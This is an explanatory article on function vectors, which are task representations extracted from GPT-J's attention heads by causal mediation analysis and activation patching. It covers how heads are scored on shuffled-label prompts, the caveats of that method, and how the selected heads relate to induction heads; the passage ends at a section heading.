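# Function vectors: task representations extracted from attention heads by causal mediation analysis

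## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and the search for a task representation

A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from the internal activity of a language model, that represents a task such as "give the opposite of this word". If a researcher adds it to the model's internal state while the model processes a single word, the model tends to carry out the task on that word, even though the prompt contains no instruction or example. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and a procedure for building such vectors from the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

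The work grew out of a question about in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt and performs it with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt for antonyms might read "Q: good A: bad Q: wet A: dry Q: early A: late Q: big A:". (Todd and colleagues used ten examples, not three, and started each Q and each A on a new line.) A capable model will most likely continue with "small", even though the prompt contains no instruction to produce antonyms.

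A prompt like this, with several input-output examples of one task followed by a query, is a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only the query, such as "Q: big A:". This gives the model little information about the task, since a definition or a remark about size would fit as well as "small" does. Todd and colleagues did much of their work on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that is small and old by present standards. On six simple tasks, including antonyms, its average zero-shot accuracy was 5.5% on queries that it answered correctly when given ten examples.

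The examples tell the model something about the task, but it is unclear what form that information takes inside the model. The model might compare the query with each example afresh, without ever representing "antonym" separately from the particular words. Or part of its internal state might represent the task itself, in which case it should be possible to find that part and transfer it to the model's processing of another prompt.

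### The residual stream and the output of one head

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one of the Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the antonym prompt, the final position is the colon after the last "A", so that vector must contain whatever makes "small" the likely answer.

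Layers change these vectors only by adding to them. The running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some layer cancels it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the stream at the last token after layer $\ell$ is

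$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (a block of neurons that works on each position separately) and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, so 448 in all. Applying the formula repeatedly, from the first layer to the last, gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j} \Big)$$

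with $h_0$ the vector for the token itself. The final state is one long sum, and every term lives in the same space. That is why it makes sense to average the output of one head, or to add up outputs from heads in different layers. Todd and colleagues also point to earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changed little, a sign that neighbouring layers use the space in similar ways.

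The sum is exact, but later layers apply non-linear operations to it. Most models also rescale the stream before each layer, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their account for simplicity. Adding twice as much of a vector therefore need not have twice the effect.

Treating $a_{\ell j}$ as a separate vector for each head needs some justification, because the usual description of a transformer doesn't include such vectors. At the final colon, a head gives a weight to every position up to and including the colon, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and takes the weighted sum of these vectors to get $\text{head}_{\ell j}$. In the usual description, the layer then joins the short vectors from all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by a single output matrix $W^O_\ell$,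 which mixes the heads' outputs.

The mixing is only apparent. Suppose a layer has two heads with two numbers each. In the multiplication, the first two rows of the output matrix meet only the numbers from head 1, and the last two rows meet only the numbers from head 2. One can therefore cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and get the same total:

$$[\text{head}_{\ell 1}, \ldots, \text{head}_{\ell J}]\, W^O_\ell = \sum_{j} \text{head}_{\ell j}\, W^O_{\ell j}, \qquad a_{\ell j} = \text{head}_{\ell j}\, W^O_{\ell j}$$

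This equation is exact. Elhage and colleagues used it to argue that heads act independently and add their results, and Todd and colleagues adopted it. From here on, "head output" means $a_{\ell j}$ at the last token of the prompt.

Todd and colleagues searched for the task only among the attention heads, because attention is the only route between positions. Perceptrons work within one position, and attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. The final colon begins with a vector that holds nothing about "good", "bad", "wet" or "dry", so anything its stream comes to contain about the examples must have arrived through attention. The restriction is reasonable for finding what delivers the task to the last token, but it leaves out whatever the perceptrons do at the example tokens before the delivery and at the colon after it.

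### Patching and indirect effects

A vector can differ between antonym prompts and translation prompts without the model using that difference to produce its output. A classifier trained on the vectors would detect the difference either way, so finding out whether the model uses it requires changing the vector and observing the effect on the output.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with a value taken from other runs. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with landmarks. The model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". They save the internal state at layer 20 over the token "Tower", then run the Colosseum prompt again with the saved state substituted at the matching position. The model now answers "Paris", so in that setting the state they moved was enough to carry the difference between the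 two landmarks. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else.

The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with variations on "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates where the model represents the language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where it recalls facts about the landmark. Patching does not detect components that behave the same on both prompts. A study of in-context learning therefore needs two prompts that differ in whether the examples show the task and in as little else as possible. One can pair a normal few-shot prompt with a shuffled-label prompt, in which the outputs are randomly reordered, so that "good" might be followed by "late" and "wet" by "bad".

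What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Moving an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while moving one from a corrupted prompt into an intact one tests whether the original activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent. If the behaviour requires two heads together, restoring either one alone has no effect, so a search that restores heads one at a time will miss both. A search that breaks heads one at a time will miss them if either head is enough on its own. Ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or an average, has the same weakness, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the loss.

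The search for function vectors restores the outputs of attention heads, so it can show that a head's output is sufficient to partly recover the right answer, but not that the model would fail without that head.

The vocabulary for these measurements comes from statistics. Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is a mediator here, a variable on a path between cause and outcome. To isolate the direct effect one can hold the aspirin fixed and vary the drug. Isolating the effect that runs through the aspirin is harder, since there is nothing one can hold fixed that would switch off the direct path. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment. With $x^*$ for no drug,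 $x$ for the drug, $Z$ for the aspirin and $Y$ for the outcome, the indirect effect for one patient is

$$Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

that is, the outcome without the drug but with the aspirin level that belongs to the drug, minus the outcome with neither. For a real patient this is normally out of reach, because finding out how much aspirin someone would take under treatment means treating them, and then they can no longer serve as untreated.

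Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a neural network does not have this problem, because researchers can run the same sentence under both conditions as often as they like. They studied gender bias, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. In one example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he", and the ratio is about 13.1. This change in the ratio is the total effect of changing the word. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measure how much the ratio changes.

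Vig and colleagues' results suggested that such effects can be concentrated in a few attention heads. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. They changed the attention weights, which determine the positions a head draws on, whereas the function vector work replaces what the head adds to the residual stream.

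In a causal mediation analysis of in-context learning, the treatment is giving the model correct examples instead of shuffled ones, the outcome is the probability of the right answer, and the mediator is some part of the model's internal state. The researcher chooses the size of that part. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, covers choices from the full vector of a layer down to a single neuron, with attention heads in between. Todd and colleagues began with the full vector of a layer.

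### Averaging a whole layer

Their first experiment is easy to describe. They collected few-shot antonym prompts, ran GPT-J on each, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after a given layer. Then they took the mean over the set of prompts $P_t$ for the task $t$:

$$\bar{h}^{\,t}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

The prompts all have different queries and examples, so averaging should mostly remove what is specific to one prompt and keep what they share. The researchers then gave GPT-J a zero-shot prompt with a word from outside the set and added the mean vector to the residual stream at the same layer. At layer 12, the model produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

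That is a modest score, but the prompt contained no antonyms, and the same vector was used for every query. The state at the last token must therefore contain some of what the examples contribute, in a form that survives averaging and works in another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found a related whole-state vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, a preprint that appeared on the same day.

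Todd and colleagues report that, across the six tasks, adding the mean raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5% on zero-shot prompts, but from 39.1% to 79.5% on shuffled-label prompts. One plausible explanation is that a shuffled-label prompt already supplies the format and the kind of word to expect, so less information has to come from the vector. The choice of layer probably matters too. Todd and colleagues made their main comparisons at about a third of the model's depth, layer 9 in GPT-J, while Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, got 29.2% from the same kind of average on the same six tasks at layer 15.

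Jorgensen and colleagues also identified a flaw in the plain average. Language model activations share a large offset from zero that is unrelated to any task. Suppose the state on prompt $i$ is $\alpha_i f + b + v_i$, where $f$ is the task, $b$ is the common offset and $v_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the prompt. Averaging shrinks the $v_i$ towards zero but leaves $b$ unchanged. Subtracting the mean activation over ordinary text, as an estimate of $b$, raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French. Antonyms improved only slightly, and at some layers the subtraction did not help.

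Subtracting an offset cleans up the average but doesn't explain where the task part came from. According to the residual stream formula, the state after layer 12 is the sum of the token's own vector, about a dozen perceptron outputs and about two hundred head outputs. There is no reason to think all of them carry the task, and if only a few heads do, a vector made from those alone should work better than the whole state. The function vector that Todd and colleagues built from ten heads did work better, reaching 57.5% on the six zero-shot tasks. To choose the ten, they had to measure how much each of the 448 heads contributes to the right answer.

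## Measuring each head's causal effect

To find which heads carry information about the task, Todd and colleagues gave the model prompts with scrambled examples and replaced one head's output at a time with what that head normally produces when the examples are correct. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head's normal output must contain something useful about the task.

### The procedure

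The first step uses intact prompts. For each task $t$, the researchers collected 100 ten-shot prompts, keeping only those on which the model ranked the correct answer first, and recorded every head's output at the last token. With $P_t$ for this set of prompts, the task average of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then made 25 shuffled-label prompts for the same task, also with ten examples each. The model processes such a prompt, $\tilde{p}$, once without interference, which gives a baseline probability for the correct answer $y$. It then processes the prompt again while the researchers overwrite the output of a single head with that head's task average. Later layers respond to the altered residual stream as they normally would. The change in the probability of $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE, on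 that prompt:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$, and the sign $:=$ marks the substitution.

After repeating this for every head and every shuffled-label prompt, the researchers averaged the results within each task and then across the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$. This gives the average indirect effect, or AIE:

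$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})$$

where $\tilde{P}_t$ is the set of 25 shuffled-label prompts for task $t$. Finally they sorted the heads by AIE and took those at the top.

The table below works through a small case with two heads, two tasks and two prompts per task. All its probabilities are invented.

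| Query and correct answer | No substitution | Head A replaced | Head B replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| big → small | 0.06 | 0.14 (+0.08) | 0.16 (+0.10) |
| early → late | 0.30 | 0.34 (+0.04) | 0.42 (+0.12) |
| Peru → Lima | 0.40 | 0.46 (+0.06) | 0.30 (−0.10) |
| Kenya → Nairobi | 0.50 | 0.52 (+0.02) | 0.42 (−0.08) |

The figures in brackets are the CIEs. Head A averages 0.06 on antonyms and 0.04 on capitals, so its AIE is 0.05. Head B's effect is larger in magnitude than head A's on every prompt, but it averages 0.11 on antonyms and −0.09 on capitals, so its AIE is only 0.01. Head A ranks higher because it helps on both tasks.

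An AIE of 0.05 is high. The largest value for any head in GPT-J is about 0.053, so even that head raises the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average.

For GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the search over 18 tasks with 25 prompts each takes 448 × 18 × 25 = 201,600 patched runs. The baselines add 450 runs and the task averages at least 1,800. The number of patched runs is proportional to the number of heads, so the same search on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 5,120 heads, would take about 2.3 million runs of a much larger model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) computed the same score for 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks with 100 prompts each, which takes about 2.7 million patched runs for each model with 1,024 heads.

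Each run can need little compute, however, because the substitution happens at the last token and no earlier position depends on that token. A program can therefore store its results for the rest of the prompt and recompute only the final position. Some later studies avoid patched runs altogether. For example, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) estimates AIE from gradients.

### Why the labels are shuffled

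A shuffled-label prompt is a better baseline than a zero-shot prompt, which differs from a few-shot prompt in many ways at once. A zero-shot prompt is much shorter, and it doesn't show that answers should be single words or, say, French. A head could earn a high score by supplying any of these things. A shuffled-label prompt already has ten questions, ten answers and the right kind of vocabulary but lacks the mapping from inputs to outputs, so a head that contributes only the format should earn a low score.

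A shuffled-label prompt still contains some of the mapping. When ten different outputs are randomly reordered, on average one returns to its original place. In a task with only two possible outputs, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, about half the pairs remain correct. The outputs as a group also reveal a good deal about the task, since a list of English words paired with unrelated French ones still suggests translation. Todd and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Min and colleagues (2022), who found that models can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. This remaining information is probably part of the reason GPT-J does so much better on shuffled-label prompts than on zero-shot ones.

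Correct guesses on shuffled prompts mostly make the measurement less sensitive. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, no head can score more than 0.1 on that prompt. Tasks that are easy to guess therefore contribute less to the AIE, and the ranking of heads depends more on tasks that shuffling disrupts. There is no obvious way for guessing to give a high score to a head unrelated to the task.

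Using raw probability as the outcome has a similar consequence. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 is twentyfold, but it adds less to the average than a rise from 0.50 to 0.53. Vig and colleagues used ratios of probabilities instead. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) scores heads by the change in the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. Either choice could reorder the heads, because it gives more weight to prompts where the right answer starts out very unlikely.

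The intact and shuffled prompts share a format, so a head could score well only because its average fits that format, and fail in others. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a test of this on Llama 3.1 70B. The averages came from prompts in one format, such as open-ended questions in English, and went into corrupted prompts in another, such as multiple choice. Across all six combinations of formats, the search still found a subset of the heads that it finds within a single format. One head in layer 31 was among the top five every time.

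### What averaging removes and what it leaves

When an intact antonym prompt ends with the query "big", the outputs of some heads at the last token may already encode the answer "small". Copying such an output into a shuffled-label prompt with the same query would raise the probability of "small" by transferring the answer, so the increase would not be evidence that the head represents the task.

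Averaging is meant to prevent this. If the prompts are independent, averaging over 100 of them shrinks the part of a head's output specific to each prompt to about a tenth of its typical size and leaves the part common to all of them unchanged. If a head only carries answers, its average would blend many different antonyms and do little to raise the probability of "small" in particular.

The common part may not be the full task, though. All the answers in the country-capital task are capital cities, so a head whose average output encodes only "some capital city" could get a positive score by making every capital more likely, including Lima. The shuffled labels already show that the answers are capitals, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

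It also matters that the average replaces the head's output, where in the experiment with whole-layer averages the researchers added it. In terms of the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the substitution has the effect

$$h_\ell(\tilde{p}) \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell(\tilde{p}) + \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})$$

If the head produces the same offset on intact and shuffled prompts, that offset appears in both of the last two terms and cancels. The common offset that Jorgensen and colleagues had to subtract from whole-layer averages is therefore not a problem for the ranking.

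The subtraction also makes the CIE ambiguous, because it combines the benefit of inserting the task average with the benefit of removing the head's original output. For example, a head that copies words from the example outputs may push the model towards wrong answers on a shuffled-label prompt. Overwriting that head's output could make the right answer more likely even if the task average contained nothing useful. This is a realistic concern because the top-ranked heads mostly attend to the example outputs. Inserting the same head's average from a different task could separate the two effects, since it would remove the same interference without supplying the right task.

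### What the search leaves out by design

The search tests heads only at the last token. Some heads might work at the example tokens, for instance by comparing each output with its input, and they would receive no score for that work, however much in-context learning depended on it. A head's score also includes the later effects of its output. If a head in layer 8 changes what a head in layer 15 attends to, the resulting gain counts towards the layer 8 head as well.

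Todd and colleagues also left out tasks that the model cannot do. They kept a task only if the model's ten-shot accuracy was higher than it would get by always giving the most common output. Of 25 tasks they tried on GPT-J, 18 passed. They excluded the rest because, if the model doesn't infer a task from ten correct examples, there is no reason to expect its heads to carry a representation of it. The results therefore describe how in-context learning works when it succeeds, but give little evidence about whether failures come from heads that don't pass on the task or from later layers that can't carry it out.

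The number of prompts also limits the precision of each head's AIE, which is an average over 450 patched runs. If a head's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an assumed figure) and the prompts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.005. That is small compared with 0.053, but it could easily change the order of heads with similar AIEs near the cut-off.

### How far this is Pearl's indirect effect

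The name "causal indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis, and the logic is recognisably Pearl's. Averaged over a population, the indirect effect in his drug example, where each untreated patient takes the aspirin that would have gone with treatment, is

$$E\big[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big] - E\big[Y_{x^*}\big]$$

Here the output of one head plays the role of the aspirin. To follow that example exactly, one would take a shuffled-label prompt that ends in "big", restore its labels, record the head's output, and insert that output when running the model on the shuffled version. Vig and colleagues did the equivalent with neurons, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* also takes the head's output from a single paired prompt.

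Todd and colleagues substitute a population average. In the medical case, this would be like giving every untreated patient the mean dose that treated patients take. Pearl distinguishes "natural" effects, in which each patient's dose is set to what that patient would have taken, from "controlled" effects, in which everyone gets a prescribed dose. He defines indirect effects only in the natural sense. The CIE is a hybrid because it switches off the direct path, as his definition does, but uses the same dose for everyone.

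The two versions, one averaging the head's outputs and the other averaging the resulting probabilities, would give the same result if the probability of the right answer were a linear function of the head's output, with the same slope on every prompt. Language models are not linear in this way. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, add that no input produces a mean activation, so the usual division into direct effects, indirect effects and interactions is undefined for it.

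This departure from Pearl's definition helps in finding task representations, because Pearl's version would give high scores to heads that carry the answer to one particular query. But it also makes the AIE harder to interpret. The AIE measures how much a generic version of the head's output helps when everything else in the prompt remains scrambled, so an AIE of 0.05 does not mean that a certain share of in-context learning flows through that head.

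### Heads that depend on other heads

The last condition, that everything else remains scrambled, is also the main reason a low score is hard to interpret, because the head may have an effect only when other heads are working normally too.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show how large this problem can be, using a task that earlier researchers had mapped in detail in the smallest standard GPT-2. The model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". The existing map lists 26 heads. Nine of these help detect that one name occurs twice, and later heads use that information to pick the other name. When the team restored heads one at a time in a corrupted prompt, the nine had effects close to zero and only one of them ranked in the top 26, whereas all nine ranked in the top 26 when the team corrupted heads one at a time in an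 intact prompt.

The search for function vector heads restores heads one at a time, so it could fail in the same way. It could miss a head that prepares information for a later head if the later head also needs something else from the prompt.

Redundancy is less of a problem when heads are restored than when they are corrupted, because a head can have a high AIE even if other heads would make up for its loss. The GPT-2 map also includes backup heads, four of which do much the same job as the main name-copying heads. These four ranked between 4th and 12th when the researchers restored heads, but between 15th and 128th when they corrupted them, because each contributes little while the rest of the model is intact.

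Some evidence suggests that interactions between heads are small. Vig and colleagues compared the effect of intervening on all of a model's heads at once with the sum of the heads' separate effects, and the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%. If this held generally, a ranking of individual scores would be a reliable guide to the effects of groups. But their two conditions differed by a single pronoun, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model has an upper bound that shrinks as the activations in the two conditions get closer. Their measurements are consistent with this. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, restoring heads and corrupting them give almost identical rankings in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation in the medium-sized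 GPT-2 is 0.15.

Shuffling the labels alters a prompt much more than changing one pronoun does, because it changes up to ten answers. We can therefore reasonably expect sizeable interactions in the search for function vector heads, but these figures come from other tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how large those interactions are.

Yin and Steinhardt ran the complementary test, leaving the examples intact and replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages taken across many tasks, which should remove information about the current one. Few-shot accuracy fell in all 12 models, and in most it fell much further than when they replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads. High-scoring heads therefore matter to ordinary few-shot performance as well as being able to restore part of it. The test does not explain why other heads score low. Some may be irrelevant, while others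 may be parts of a mechanism that no single substitution can restart.

### Negative effects and the choice of tasks

Because the procedure keeps the heads with the highest AIE, it discards any head whose task average makes the right answer less likely, though such a head can be closely involved in the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three small Pythia models on prompts that require inferring a rule that labels pairs of digits A or B. Among the heads that respond to the example labels, some make the correct answer more likely and others make it less likely. Removing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In the smallest model, on one type of rule, the two groups were of similar strength, and removing both left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged.

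Wang did not select these heads by AIE, so it is uncertain how many would have negative scores under Todd and colleagues' procedure. The models also started barely above chance. The largest gain took accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4% on a task with two possible answers. Still, the result shows that a head can respond to the examples without helping the model answer correctly.

Wang also found that a head's role can depend on the task. In the smallest model, a group of six heads opposed the correct answer on one type of rule but supported it on antonyms, where removing them lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. Averaging over tasks hides such differences, as it does for head B in the invented table. A strong effect on a single task can also inflate a head's average. A head with an effect of 0.45 on one of the 18 tasks and none on the others would have an AIE of 0.025, about half the maximum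 in GPT-J. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reduces this risk by computing a separate AIE for each task and keeping heads that score consistently high.

All 18 tasks used to rank the heads are what Todd and colleagues call abstractive tasks, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt. They include the six used in the main evaluations, so the researchers chose the heads partly by how well they work on tasks later used to test them. The room for overfitting is limited because they fitted only the choice of heads and based that choice on 18 tasks. Yin and Steinhardt avoided the overlap by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring the effect of removing them on 19 others. In the original study, the extractive tasks provide a cleaner check because none of them influenced the ranking. In these tasks, the answer appears in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the only fruit in a list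 that otherwise contains animals.

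## The heads that are selected

Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the highest AIE in GPT-J, about 2% of the model's 448 heads. Most of the ten are in the early-middle layers, including 8-1 (layer 8, head 1) and 12-10. Head 24-6 is an exception, near the end of the 28-layer model.

Using ten heads is a practical choice. The researchers built function vectors from different numbers of heads and found that zero-shot accuracy began to level off at around ten on most of the 18 tasks. Accuracy on some tasks kept improving with more heads, so the heads just below the cut-off are probably not very different from those just above it.

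The top ten heads do not seem to have been selected because of just one or two tasks. Todd and colleagues also mapped the effects for each task separately, and largely the same heads had high effects each time. They judged this from heat maps and did not measure the overlap, but it fits with their finding that the same ten heads give working vectors for the extractive tasks, which the ranking left out.

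The location of the heads is less certain. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied GPT-J and a newer model on antonyms and on negation tasks, such as picking the word "not" out of a sentence. They describe the key heads as coming from middle and late layers. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since layer 12 of 28 could count as early-middle or as middle. But the tasks also differ, and which layers matter may depend somewhat on the tasks used to rank the heads.

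### Why each head's effect is small

The highest AIE of any head in GPT-J, about 0.053, is small compared with the effect of the function vector, which is the sum of the ten selected heads' average outputs. When Todd and colleagues added that vector to shuffled-label prompts, accuracy on the six main tasks rose from 39.1% to 90.8%.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different measures. The AIE is a change in probability, while accuracy is how often the right answer ranks first. If the right answer has a probability of 0.20 and the leading wrong answer has 0.22, raising the right answer's probability by 0.05 is enough to make it rank first. The AIE is also an average over 18 tasks, and on a few, such as synonyms and sentiment, even the full function vector has little effect on zero-shot prompts.

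The way a model computes probabilities also makes single effects look small. Head outputs add up in the residual stream, and approximately in the logits, but probability is not a linear function of the logits. In an invented example, the right answer competes with one wrong answer and starts 3 logits behind, with a probability of 0.05. A head that adds 0.6 to the right answer's logit raises its probability to 0.08. Ten such heads would put it 3 logits ahead, with a probability of 0.95. The joint gain is about two and a half times the sum of the ten separate gains, because each head alone acts where probability rises slowly with the logit.

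Finally, each head may supply only part of the task. When a single head's output is substituted, the other nine heads still produce their outputs for scrambled examples, so the other parts are missing. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found a clear case of this division of labour in Gemma-2, a model with nine billion parameters. The model had to continue a pattern of sums that were all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". With 16 examples, it did so 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with those the same heads produce when the sums are correct, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

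Ye and colleagues tested what each head contributed by adding its output to a prompt in which the model only has to repeat a digit. One head raised the logit of the digit above the input, another lowered the logit of the digit below it, a third favoured all digits larger than the input, and a fourth lowered the logit of the input digit itself. None of these outputs amounts to "add one", but the sum of the outputs of nine heads (the original six and three weaker ones) does.

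Ye and colleagues' heads are different from the ones Todd and colleagues selected. In the smallest Llama 2 model, where Ye and colleagues compared the two sets, their heads lie in layers 29 to 31 and the function vector heads lie before layer 20, with no overlap. The result shows that several heads can share one simple function between them, which makes the same arrangement plausible for the ten heads in GPT-J, but it does not describe those ten.

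### Where the heads attend

From the last token of a few-shot prompt, the ten heads attend mainly to the output words of the examples, which in the antonym prompt would be "bad", "dry" and "late". Todd and colleagues show the same pattern on several kinds of task, including plurals, past tenses and capital cities.

The relation between "good" and "bad" can be computed only once the model reaches "bad", so the output word is a sensible place to look for the task. Earlier layers may already have compared the two words and stored the result at that position. Ye and colleagues found evidence of something similar in their arithmetic prompts. One group of heads appears to register, at the position of each example's answer, that the answer differs from the expected one. The heads that produce the "add one" function then attend to those positions from the final equals sign.

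However, an attention pattern is not enough to determine what a head picks up. A head takes a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position, and a position with a large weight can contribute little if its vector $v_i$ is small. The pattern also doesn't show whether a head that attends to "bad" carries the relation between "good" and "bad", the word "bad" itself, or only the fact that the answer is an adjective.

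### The overlap with induction heads

An induction head could attend to the same words without representing a task. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again later, the head attends to "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Elhage and colleagues first described these heads in small models, and later researchers proposed that they are the main source of in-context learning.

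In a few-shot prompt, the current token is the colon after the final "A", and in every example the output word follows that same colon. An induction head would therefore attend to the outputs, although it would have to take the "A" into account to favour them over the inputs, which follow the colon after each "Q". As a result, we cannot distinguish an induction head from a head that does something more abstract by its attention pattern on few-shot prompts.

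The prefix-matching test separates them by using text whose only pattern is repetition. The model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, in which token A is followed by token B and later appears again. The test measures a head's attention from the second A to the earlier B, averaged over many positions. Random tokens form no words or sentences, so a head can find B only by matching tokens exactly.

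Todd and colleagues measured the prefix-matching score of every head in GPT-J. Three of the ten function vector heads scored high: 8-1 (0.49), 12-10 (0.56) and 24-6 (0.31). Head 12-10, for example, gives more than half of its attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The other seven function vector heads did not score high, even though they also attend to the output words in few-shot prompts. Some other heads had high prefix-matching scores but low AIEs.

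Being an induction head is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high AIE. It is less clear what the three heads that score high on both measures contribute. The induction test measures attention, not what a head adds to the residual stream, so these heads might copy words, carry the task, or do both. If they copy, their average output over many antonym prompts would be a blend of typical answers, which could still help a little. In that case, part of their AIE could also come from replacing output that would otherwise promote the scrambled answers.

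Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 other models, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores are still related, since the heads with the highest AIEs in most models are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

The relation may arise during training. In a series of Pythia models with saved checkpoints, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while high AIEs appeared only around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended with high AIEs had high induction scores early on, which declined as their AIEs rose. No head moved in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is an early stage of a more complex mechanism, though they also consider that some heads may implement both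 mechanisms. Under either explanation, it would be unsurprising for a few heads to have both properties, as three do in GPT-J.

The overlap affects tests of which kind of head few-shot performance depends on. Yin and Steinhardt first removed induction heads without regard to their AIE, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. In models above one billion parameters, when they spared the 2% of heads with the highest AIEs, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing high-AIE heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads in these larger models thus came from heads that also had a high AIE.

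A head with a low prefix-matching score may still perform another kind of induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. They searched for these heads using repeated random sequences that end in a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They looked for heads whose output, just before the word begins, makes its second token more likely, since such a head must carry information about more than the next token. These concept-level heads attend to the last token of the word's earlier occurrence, where the model has the whole word available. Few of them are among the top token-level heads.

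Feucht and colleagues gave the smallest Llama 2 model a list of words followed by the start of a matching list, such as their translations. Removing the concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. When they removed the token-level heads instead, the model could still translate but lost its ability to copy nonsense.

A test on random tokens detects only token-level matching, so some of the seven low-scoring heads in GPT-J might match meaningful units. But that would not be enough to explain their AIE, because averaging removes most of what a head copies from any one prompt.

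### Heads that work against the right answer

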